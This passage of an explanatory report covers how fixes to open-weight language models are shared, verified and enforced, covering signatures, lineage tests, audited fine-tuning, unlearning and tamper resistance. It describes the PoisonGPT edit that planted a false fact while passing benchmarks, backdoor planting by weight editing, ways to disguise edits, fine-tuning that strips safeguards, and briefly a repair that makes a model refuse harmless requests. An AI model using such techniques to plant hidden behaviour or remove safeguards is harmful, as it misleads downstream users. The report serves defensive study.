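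Technical work doesn't have to produce new weights, since a model's repository can also hold the programs that prepare its data and run it. Still, other long-lived discussions were clearly different. On the page for Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, a single Hugging Face employee who answered support questions wrote 29% of the comments. People filled long threads about Meta's Llama 3 with complaints that Meta had refused them access.

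People kept discussing Llama 3 and Whisper even though their training processes weren't open, so openness isn't necessary for lasting discussion. It may matter more for whether outsiders can contribute. Geneformer also had a responsive maintainer and users who shared a scientific field, and one model isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered.

### Work that outlasts a model

Choksi and colleagues looked only at Hugging Face, but suggested that longer-lasting communities might be found on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, a section of Reddit for people who run models on their own computers. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) followed this suggestion in *Open AI in the Wild*. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and analysed 134 of the most discussed posts on relevant topics, with 2,270 comments.

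Members often posted something useful but unfinished, and others added what was missing. The creator of a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM couldn't afford to train larger versions, so other members donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. Members also pooled their tests of quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so they fit on ordinary hardware.

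Some of the results work with many models and remain useful when a newer one comes out. Members backed a common file format, GGUF, after repeated format changes had broken people's setups. One experienced member started a separate version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, as a more stable option. A discussion about how to test systems that retrieve documents led another member to build a toolkit for testing them.

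Lee and colleagues chose busy threads, so their study shows that such cooperation happens but not how often requests for help go unanswered. Much of the effort went into getting models to run at all, work the researchers think developers should do before release. The WizardVicunaLM volunteers produced new models rather than correcting a fault in an old one.

Interviews with developers show a similar division of labour. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) spoke to 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. The developers worked with outsiders on models, data, software, tests and access to computing. But after a release, the people who adapted a model seldom dealt directly with its developers.

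Two regional projects are examples of this cooperation. AI Singapore, based at the National University of Singapore, adapts models from Meta and Google to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. GoTo, an Indonesian company, further adapted SEA-LION for a customer-service assistant that works in languages including Javanese and Sundanese. Unusually, AI Singapore has also had contact with the original developers. Meta gave it early access to models, and Google helped it build SEA-LION's fourth version.

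The SpeakLeash Foundation in Poland makes its Bielik models by adapting models from the French company Mistral to Polish. About 100 active volunteers have built tools for collecting and checking data, and the wider community has given more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic language. But a small internal team does most of the training, on a Polish supercomputer. One of the developers said few other people in Poland had the necessary expertise.

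The 14 projects are mostly successful and well known, and the interviews covered only developers. People who worked on failed projects, or who offered help that was never used, might describe less cooperation.

### Why do so few changes reach the original weights?

One explanation is that new models make old ones obsolete before anyone can organise their upkeep. The waves of comments on MLX models fit this, and a developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said that many AI projects disappear after a month or two. But the timing doesn't establish the cause, because people may also leave a model when nobody fixes it. A model may also still be in use after the comments stop, since users such as the clinics could run theirs for years without posting.

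Cost is the explanation with the most direct support. Developers told Linåker and colleagues that access to computing was a serious obstacle even for well-funded organisations, and members of r/LocalLLaMA considered retraining a large model from scratch out of reach. But small changes are cheap, and people make many of them. A developer at Meta estimated that users had fine-tuned and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions of Llama. The cost of computing therefore can't explain why so few of these changes go back into the original model.

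Choksi and colleagues also argue that weights are poorly suited to collaboration because they hide the individual choices behind them, whereas a line of code has an author and other people can debate it. This is plausible, because it is hard to tell what a change to the weights does, but the evidence is thin. None of these studies measured how long it takes to review such a change. Readable code also doesn't guarantee contributions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, receives few outside contributions to its training software, GPT-NeoX, because the work demands so much expertise.

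Finally, owners may have little reason to accept changes. A developer with limited computing power may gain more from building a better model than from updating an old one. Companies usually keep the final say over their models, and some keep their training methods secret. Non-profits can also have good reason to be cautious. EleutherAI keeps central control of its main software tools because thousands of people rely on one of them, and a careless change could break their work.

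When owners do use outside findings, the benefit may come only with a later model. Researchers outside Ai2 traced some strange failures of language models to tokens that had rarely appeared in training. An Ai2 developer said that this had led to work that improved Ai2's own models, but earlier versions would still have the fault.

Counting how many weight changes outsiders offer, and how many of those owners refuse, would help separate these explanations. Few offers would suggest that cost, lack of expertise or lack of interest holds outsiders back, while many refusals would suggest that the obstacle is the owners or the difficulty of review.

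### Are forks a form of maintenance?

Defenders of open models could reply that communities do maintain them, through forks (copies developed separately from the original), adapters such as low-rank updates, and shared data, and that looking for changes to the original weights misses this work. There is a lot of this work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tuned versions. Lee and colleagues note that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a layer of "developer intermediaries" who specialise in adapting other people's models, for example by making them more efficient.

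But maintenance also means getting a repair to everyone whose model has the fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. If the clinics correct a dose in their copy, every other descendant of the same model still gives the old dose. Those descendants would also be difficult to find. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, and that their spread is hard to track.

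Some forks also make a model worse for other users. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that descendants of multilingual models tend to drift towards English only, the opposite of what SEA-LION and Bielik set out to do. Their model cards also get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so a clinic that picks a distant descendant may learn little about its ancestors' faults.

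Unhappy contributors to a software project have some power over its owners because they could fork it and take the community with them. Choksi and colleagues doubt that this works for models, because most people have moved to a newer release by the time a fork could attract a following.

Forks still depend on the original developer for each new generation. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, warns that later versions may be released under stricter terms or not at all. A community could go on fine-tuning the last version, but it couldn't rebuild the model from a different mix of data without the training data and methods, which many developers don't release.

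Shared data, unlike a low-rank update, can be used with different models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a collection of training examples called Infinity Instruct, and within three months other developers had used it to train more than 130 models. If the clinics published their dose questions with the correct answers, a hospital with a different model could use them too, and the clinics could reuse them whenever they changed models. Someone would still have to revise the answers whenever the regulator changed a dose, but a pharmacist could do that without editing any weights.

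## How can a change be tested and verified?

Suppose the clinics publish their corrected model, and a hospital that prescribes the same drug wants to install it. The hospital has to rely on three separate claims:

- The file is the one that the clinics released.
- The clinics made the model in the way they describe, for example by fine-tuning MedGemma on a stated set of examples.
- The model gives the new dose wherever it should, and everything that worked before still works.

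Each claim needs its own evidence. A file can arrive intact but contain a wrong dose, and a model can pass all the hospital's tests even if a stranger made it from unknown data.

### Is this the file that the publisher released?

Hashing, which the Apertus developers planned to use on personal data, can also show whether two files are identical. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. If the clinics publish the code on their website, the hospital can compute the code for its downloaded file and compare the two. A mismatch reveals that the download was damaged or came from an altered copy on another site. The comparison doesn't help if an intruder replaces both the file and the code on the clinics' site.

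A digital signature makes this attack harder. The clinics keep a secret number, called a private key, and publish a matching public key. They use the private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but the intruder would also have to steal the private key to produce a valid one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the table used to split text into tokens. The software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so swapping any file invalidates the signature. Publishers can use their own keys or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, a publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, and signs with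 a temporary key, so there is no long-term key to lose. The service records the signature in a public log.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It is not evidence of how the model behaves, because the software can sign any model, safe or harmful. It also covers only that exact version. If the hospital compresses the model to fit its machines, the clinics' signature no longer matches, and the hospital has to sign the new version itself. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains make it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). A chain of signatures could help identify that participant afterwards, but every signature would be valid despite the harmful behaviour.

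### A false fact that a benchmark missed

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed that an ordinary benchmark can miss a small edit. For a project called PoisonGPT, its staff used ROME to make EleutherAI's GPT-J give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. On ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

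Mithril was developing a product for tracing the origin of models, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. But arithmetic supports its point, because a more precise edit affects fewer answers on a broad test. MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has about 14,000 questions. If one of them covered the edited fact, the wrong answer would lower the score by about 0.007 percentage points.

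Comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's release would have exposed the edit. A signature would have helped only people who checked the signer's name carefully, since the impostor could have signed the file under the misspelled name.

### Can anyone find an edit in the weights?

An investigator who has the official model file can subtract its weights from those in the suspect file. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero for every matrix except one, whose rows are all multiples of the same row. In the earlier two-number example, these rows are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Under ROME's formula, the shared row is (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where k∗ is the key of the edited subject, so multiplying by C recovers the key, apart from its scale. The investigator could then compute the keys for a long list of names and look for a match to find whose facts had changed.

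Rounding blurs this pattern slightly when software saves the file. Further fine-tuning blurs it much more, because it changes every matrix. A dishonest editor could lightly fine-tune the model to hide an edit, and an honest one will often have fine-tuned it for other reasons.

Detecting an edit is harder without the original model, though researchers have made progress on ROME. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found that ROME leaves unusual patterns in the edited matrix. Using only the altered weights, they inferred the answer the edit had inserted with more than 95% accuracy, and they restored at least 80% of the original answers by undoing the edits. These methods rely on traces of one known technique, so an attacker could use a different one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), by the same lead author, detects edits made with several methods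 from the model's hidden states and output probabilities, but someone must first ask about the right fact.

### Does the model descend from the one it names?

The hospital might next want to confirm that the clinics' model came from MedGemma. A hash can't show this, because fine-tuning has changed the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a way to test whether two models share ancestry using only their weights.

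Their method multiplies the first and second matrices of a feed-forward block, W_in and W_out, which gives a square matrix M = W_out W_in, with d rows and columns. In trained models, M tends to contain a large multiple of the identity matrix I. Models with no common ancestor share this feature, so the method removes it:

E = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the entries on M's diagonal. If M has rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), then tr(M) is 4 and d is 2, so the method subtracts 2 from each diagonal entry and E has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). E depends on the particular training run. The method rescales each E to length 1, pairs the best-matching blocks of the two models, and averages the similarity of the pairs. The result is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

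Someone could try to disguise a copied model by shuffling the neurons inside each block, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. If P is the shuffle, the matrices W_in and W_out become PW_in and W_outPᵀ. Their product, W_outPᵀPW_in, is still M because PᵀP is the identity. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled four public models this way, a direct comparison of the weights lost about 95% of its signal, while their score did not change.

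They also compared the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape:

| Model | Relation to Llama 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned from it | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Fine-tuned from it | 0.995 |
| Code Llama | Trained from it on a large amount of code | 0.336 |
| Seven others, including Baichuan and Yi | Trained separately | 0.0004 or less |

In tests on small GPT-2 models, the score also distinguished true descendants from distilled models, which learn from another model's answers but start from fresh weights. The distilled models averaged 0.002, although they had learned to behave like their teachers.

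The formal guarantee is weaker than these gaps suggest. The method classifies two models as related if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model in a comparison group. If the group contains n representative models, the chance of a false match is at most 1/(n + 1), or 12.5% for seven models. Someone could also deliberately alter a model to evade detection. In a small test network, lowering the score to the threshold reduced the network's usefulness by only 1.5%, though pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced it by 12%.

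A high score doesn't show which model came first or what happened in between. In the GPT-2 tests, models with a low-rank update added to their weights scored at least 0.996. PoisonGPT would probably have scored about as high against GPT-J, because it was made from GPT-J by inserting one false fact.

The method works only for models with the same number of layers and the same width. Other methods feed the same text to both models and compare their activations, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that similar activations can mislead. One widely used similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, on a scale where 1 means identical, because the sets had many more dimensions than samples. A corrected version gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other,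 and one small Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

Tang and colleagues think separately trained models come to represent text in similar ways because they learn from similar data, so they instead compare how activations change from layer to layer. They report that this method distinguishes related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, pruning and merging.

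### Auditing a training run

Shared ancestry doesn't show which examples the clinics used or whether they trained the model as they described. If the clinics had hired a cloud company to do the training, they might have the same doubts about the company. The company could skip steps to save money, or an insider could add poisoned examples. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call the missing assurance computational integrity, meaning that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input.

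One source of such assurance is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data isolated from the rest of the machine. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it is running. These environments have too little memory to train a large language model, so Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use them only to check samples of the work. Their system, AFTUNE, follows these steps:

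1. The company publishes a hash of the starting model, and the client hashes the training data.
2. The company trains the model on ordinary processors and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. It saves the signals that enter and leave each block, as well as the weights at the start and end, and sends the client their hashes.
3. When training is over, the client chooses which blocks to check.
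4. A trusted environment on the company's servers loads the saved data for those blocks, checks the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

The company has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will choose. The client never sees the weights, so the method also works for hosted models. The largest model tested was Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion weights. Training it on 2,048 examples took 11% to 28% longer than usual and produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records. By comparison, training a much smaller image model entirely inside a trusted environment took about 31 times as long as usual.

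If the company tampers with k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching it is roughly

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

Skipping a quarter of the training steps affects a quarter of the blocks, so checking 5% of all blocks exposes the fraud 87.3% of the time. A small change is much harder to catch. If someone alters a tenth of the weights at one step, the change may fall within a single block, and a client who checks half the blocks then has only a 50% chance of finding it. A ROME-style edit slipped into the run would be just as hard to catch, since it alters one matrix in one layer.

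Jin and colleagues tested two known methods for planting backdoors by weight editing. Both left large discrepancies when the trusted environment repeated the affected blocks, so the hard part is choosing the right block to check. A client can avoid that choice by checking every block. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the paper's figures imply 128 blocks at about 48 seconds each. Checking them all would take about 1.7 hours on one machine, compared with 76 seconds for the training run itself. Several machines could share the work.

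The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between processors. In the training tests, successful attacks needed changes far larger than the rounding errors. When the researchers checked a model's answers instead of its training, the common 16-bit number format was too coarse, so an attack could stay within the permitted error. They recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers. The scheme also depends on the trusted hardware being secure.

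### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof could convince the clinics that the company had done a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs or requiring special hardware. Such proofs rely on random checks. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C is the product of A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation would take about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare Cr with A(Br), which takes about 50 million multiplications and would almost always expose a wrong C.

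*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate check of this kind for low-rank updates. The trainer first commits to the matrices, which fixes their values without disclosing them. Some steps, such as turning attention scores into shares, involve more than addition and multiplication. For these, the trainer proves that each result appears in a public table of correct results. The proof covers the model's predictions, the gradients and the weight updates. The researchers applied it to models with up to 13 billion weights.

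*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence about the training data. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the starting weights and training settings, along with a single code for the whole dataset. This code comes from a Merkle tree, which hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs until one code remains. Changing any example would change the code. To prove that an example belongs to a set of 200,000, the trainer needs about 18 hashes. The trainer can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as a maximum of 600 medical examples in each pass through the data, without showing which examples it used.

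The system proves every training step separately, then folds the proofs into one. For updates of rank 8, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. For rank 16, each step took about 31 seconds. The final proof was about four megabytes, and a laptop could check it in a fifth of a second. The approximations needed for the proof raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

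These timings need confirmation. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they trained or give its size, and their reference list credits some papers to the wrong authors. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes for proving one token of output from a 13-billion-weight model. Akgül's figure of 17 seconds for proving a whole training step is hard to reconcile with that unless the model was much smaller.

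| Method | What the trainer must record or publish | What the check can establish | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage score | Nothing | Two models share an ancestor | 5 milliseconds for a pair of small GPT-2 models | About 8 billion weights |
| Audit by replay | Hashes of the starting model, data and block boundaries | The sampled blocks followed the agreed procedure | 11–28% more training time for the largest model | 14 billion weights |
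| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments to the weights, and in one system to the data and settings | Every step of a low-rank update followed the agreed procedure | 17–31 seconds per step in one system | 13 billion weights |

None of these checks shows that the training examples are true. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about programs that fetch information from the web. Trusted computing can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate. If the clinics' examples contained the wrong dose, an auditor could still confirm that the model had learned from exactly those examples.

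### Why finished weights cannot prove deletion

A former patient of the clinics may want proof that a model no longer depends on certain letters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the finished weights can't provide that proof, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

A model with one weight, w, shows how. Suppose each training step moves w part of the way towards the average x̄ of a small batch of examples:

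w → w + η(x̄ − w)

where η sets the size of the step. If the patient's letter has the value 1 and another letter has the value 3, their average is 2. Two other letters that each have the value 2 give exactly the same update. If every batch that contains the patient's letter has a substitute like this, training with and without the letter ends at the same weight.

The same file could therefore come from a training run that used the letter or from one that didn't, and the clinics have something to unlearn only in the first case. A dishonest trainer could leave the model unchanged and present a record of a run without the letter. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, so an auditor has to examine that procedure. Tests of forgetting can catch a model that still reveals the letter, but passing them doesn't prove deletion.

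It is less clear how easily someone could forge such a record for a real model. Thudi and colleagues' forged batches reproduced the original updates only approximately. Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, examined saved models from training runs and proved that no other batch could have produced exactly the same step. They also found that small errors grew into visible differences during training. An auditor could therefore reject many forgeries by requiring exact agreement, but a check that allows for rounding could still accept some. Neither result helps a patient who has only the final file, because it doesn't contain the intermediate steps.

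The clinics could give the patient better evidence by committing to a list of letters that leaves out the disputed ones, then repeating the fine-tuning under an audit. This would show how they made the new model, but the patient would still have to trust them to delete the old one.

### Regression gates

Evidence about how the clinics made a model doesn't show the hospital whether the model works. Software teams check this with a regression gate, a rule that blocks a change unless it passes a set of tests. A regression is something that worked before the change and fails after it.

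*LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions that a patch to TuringThinker-7B, a company's internal model, had to meet. The model needed to get better at programming, and the team could replace at most 2% of its roughly 650,000 code training examples. The patch had to improve scores on two programming benchmarks, while scores on two sets of mathematics problems could fall by no more than one point. The company released a patch containing 9,697 examples, about 1.5% of the total.

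To choose what to fix, the team gave the model nine attempts at each programming problem and counted the problem as a failure only if all nine were wrong. This made them less likely to work on problems the model had missed by bad luck, but a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail all nine attempts 39% of the time.

The published comparison uses a smaller patch of 3,412 examples, which replaced the same number of old examples. The "before" model received the same further training without the patch.

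| Test | Before | After | Runs | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces, 65 programming problems | 12.60% | 15.19% | 16 | Must improve |
| LiveCodeBench, 175 programming problems | 42.64% | 48.75% | 16 | Must improve |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 53.33% | 57.78% | 3 | May fall by one point |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 93.33% | 93.00% | 3 | May fall by one point |

The programming gains are well supported, and the team used none of the LiveCodeBench problems to design the patch. The mathematics rule is a much weaker test. The AIME scores are consistent with 30 problems attempted three times each, or 90 answers. One extra wrong answer would lower the score by 1.1 points and break the rule. This could easily happen by chance, since a score near 50% on 90 independent answers has a standard error of about five points. To distinguish a one-point fall from chance when scores are near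 50%, the team would need roughly 20,000 answers from each model.

The 2% limit makes a patch easier to review, but a small change can still have large effects. The gate also covers only programming and mathematics. As PatchBench showed for steering, a repair can barely change exam scores yet make the model refuse harmless requests. The hospital would therefore need to test behavior closely related to the change as well as unrelated behavior.

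A test should compare individual answers as well as total scores. Suppose a hospital puts the same 1,000 questions to the original and changed models. If 12 answers go from wrong to right and 10 go from right to wrong, the score rises by 0.2 percentage points even though the change introduced ten new errors. Researchers call these errors negative flips. A pharmacist can read all ten and decide whether any are dangerous.

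### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the questions that staff really ask. If the hospital draws n of those questions at random, the chance that the model passes them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes all n tests, setting the probability of seeing no failures to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. If staff ask 200 dosing questions a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean about two wrong answers a day.

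The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare fault, such as one that appears in one prompt in a million:

| Random tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.0005% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.0025% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 3 million | One in a million | 95% |

Even 10,000 random prompts would miss such a fault 99% of the time. A backdoor could appear even less often, because an attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type. Random testing therefore gives good evidence about everyday errors but almost none about deliberate sabotage, for which the hospital has to rely more on knowing who made the model and how.

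The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question about a dose don't count as a thousand independent tests, since the model may treat them all alike. An engineer's invented questions may lack the abbreviations and half-finished sentences that ward staff type. The hospital could estimate the overall failure rate from a random sample of its own records, then separately test the cases its pharmacists fear most. Those extra cases can reveal faults, but they don't belong in the calculation because they aren't a random sample.

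### When the provider changes the model

Customers of a hosted model may have to test an unannounced change they didn't request. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an example in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. A person could ignore these marks, but they would break a program that ran the output automatically.

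Under one proposal, each customer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its own product. The customer groups its tests by the type of harm a failure would cause, runs each test several times, and compares each group's results with that group's threshold. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, format 100% of its structured output correctly and produce no known security faults. With separate thresholds, a gain in one group can't hide a loss in another. If any group falls short, a review is required before the customer adopts the new version.

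Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, using 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and others added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. The test was too small to measure how often such failures happen. Five correct answers in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, so they don't show that a model meets a 100% requirement.

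In one case, a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it, but chance could also explain the result. A model that fails a test 20% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that strict thresholds could cause too many false alarms. With 20 independent groups of tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, 64% of checks would produce at least one false alarm.

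A gate can block an update only if the old version is still available. If the provider changes a model without changing its name, the customer can rewrite its prompts, switch to another model or stop using the service, but can't return to the old version.

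## Can a fix be enforced on copies that others hold?

When OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, every ChatGPT user got it, whether they wanted it or not. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. Casper and colleagues contrast the two cases and report more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. If OpenAI found a fault in that model, it could publish corrected weights and remove the old file from its own page, but the copies people already had would keep working as before.

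A car manufacturer that recalls a faulty brake can usually trace the owners through registration records, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such list. Even if it asked for a name before each download, it wouldn't know about people who got the model from someone else. Each holder can install a patch, ignore it, or install it and later go back to the old file. The clinics would face the same problem if other hospitals downloaded their corrected model and the regulator then changed the dose again.

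Withdrawing a model still makes it harder for new users to find. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has allowed the European Commission to restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model, but no provider can collect files from computers it has no connection to.

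Developers have therefore looked for changes to the weights that would survive whatever a holder does next.

### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

A holder can undo a fix by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring back material that unlearning had suppressed. Deliberate relearning is even more effective, and the paper cites tests from 2024 in which recovery rates exceeded 88%.

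Their own experiments use a test from that earlier work. The researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on 80% of them, and then ask it about the other 20%. They choose the two parts to share as little information as possible, so if the model gets better at the 20%, most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Xiao and colleagues explain the recovery by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few strong directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while a long tail of weak directions carries details of particular texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong directions. For a direction with variance σ², they estimate that the share of the change that relearning reverses after T steps is roughly

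1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.1 for a strong direction and 0.001 for a weak one. After 30 steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the strong direction but only 3% in the weak one. After 3,000 steps, the weak direction reaches 95% too, so by this formula a change in the weak directions only delays recovery. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that recovery there might stay incomplete, because the updates from different examples largely cancel out.

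Their defence, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the strongest other directions from an activation h before calculating the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − (h · v₀)v₀ − (h · v₁)v₁ − …

Each v is one of the removed directions, scaled to length 1. If the only strong direction is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4), and unlearning can act only on what remains.

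The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on the hazardous-knowledge questions, where guessing scores 25%. The basic method, MLP Breaking, changes the outputs of feed-forward blocks to make them closer to perpendicular to their original values. CIR is an earlier technique that removes strong directions from the training gradient.

| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | After relearning | Biology, after unlearning | After relearning |
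|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Together, the two techniques resisted relearning well and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than a point. But most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone lowered the relearned scores by only 1.3 to 3.8 points, and adding it to CIR lowered them by a further 3.3 to 5.6 points. The explanation has better support, because when the researchers removed random directions instead of the strongest ones, the relearned cybersecurity score was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

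Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning. They leave open whether the defence withstands jailbreaks, or quantisation, which can also revive suppressed knowledge. The test also does not cover someone who teaches the model the missing facts again from a textbook.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a safeguard, such as refusing dangerous requests, against later fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer simulates the attack in advance. The training software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the real weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, it looks for weights θ that minimise

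K(θ) + λ · average of H(A(θ))

K measures the loss of ordinary abilities, A(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack A, and H measures how well the attack worked. The number λ sets how much resistance matters relative to ability. The method may fail against attacks the developer didn't simulate. Casper and colleagues note that each method of this kind has trained models against only a narrow class of attacks.

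In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, trying 40 settings for each kind. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means a specific and convincing answer. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a broken model that agrees to everything isn't much use to an attacker.

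Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. These scores are worst cases, each the most damaging result from up to 360 attempts per model, and a single attempt might do less harm. The test also measured whether models refuse requests, not whether they contain dangerous knowledge. Still, an attacker can make as many attempts as their budget allows, and nobody will notice the ones that fail.

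Other outside tests have also been discouraging. Casper and colleagues write that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

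A defence can be useful without being unbreakable, and Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. But they also point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to do this, because anyone who removes a safeguard can upload the modified model for others. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing, though it is unclear how much bigger.

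Few developers publish such tests before releasing a model. When their review came out in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

People who hold a copy of a model can't recover knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, the filter worked in several stages and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside tests have found that defences added after training resist several hundred. Kyle O'Brien, who led the work, also co-wrote the review,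 so the review's assessment of it isn't independent.

The filter discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper in the input, and a model with a search tool might find such a paper itself. Casper and colleagues report that one unlearning technique blocked such answers at first, but that fine-tuning could remove the block.

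Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than others. Removing a whole field of science or engineering gives fairly durable protection, but removing toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. OpenAI's researchers examined a version of filtering for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Cybersecurity is even harder to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

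Filtering also cannot help with a fault that nobody foresaw, such as a drug dose that was correct during training but changed a year later.

### Would resistance also block repairs?

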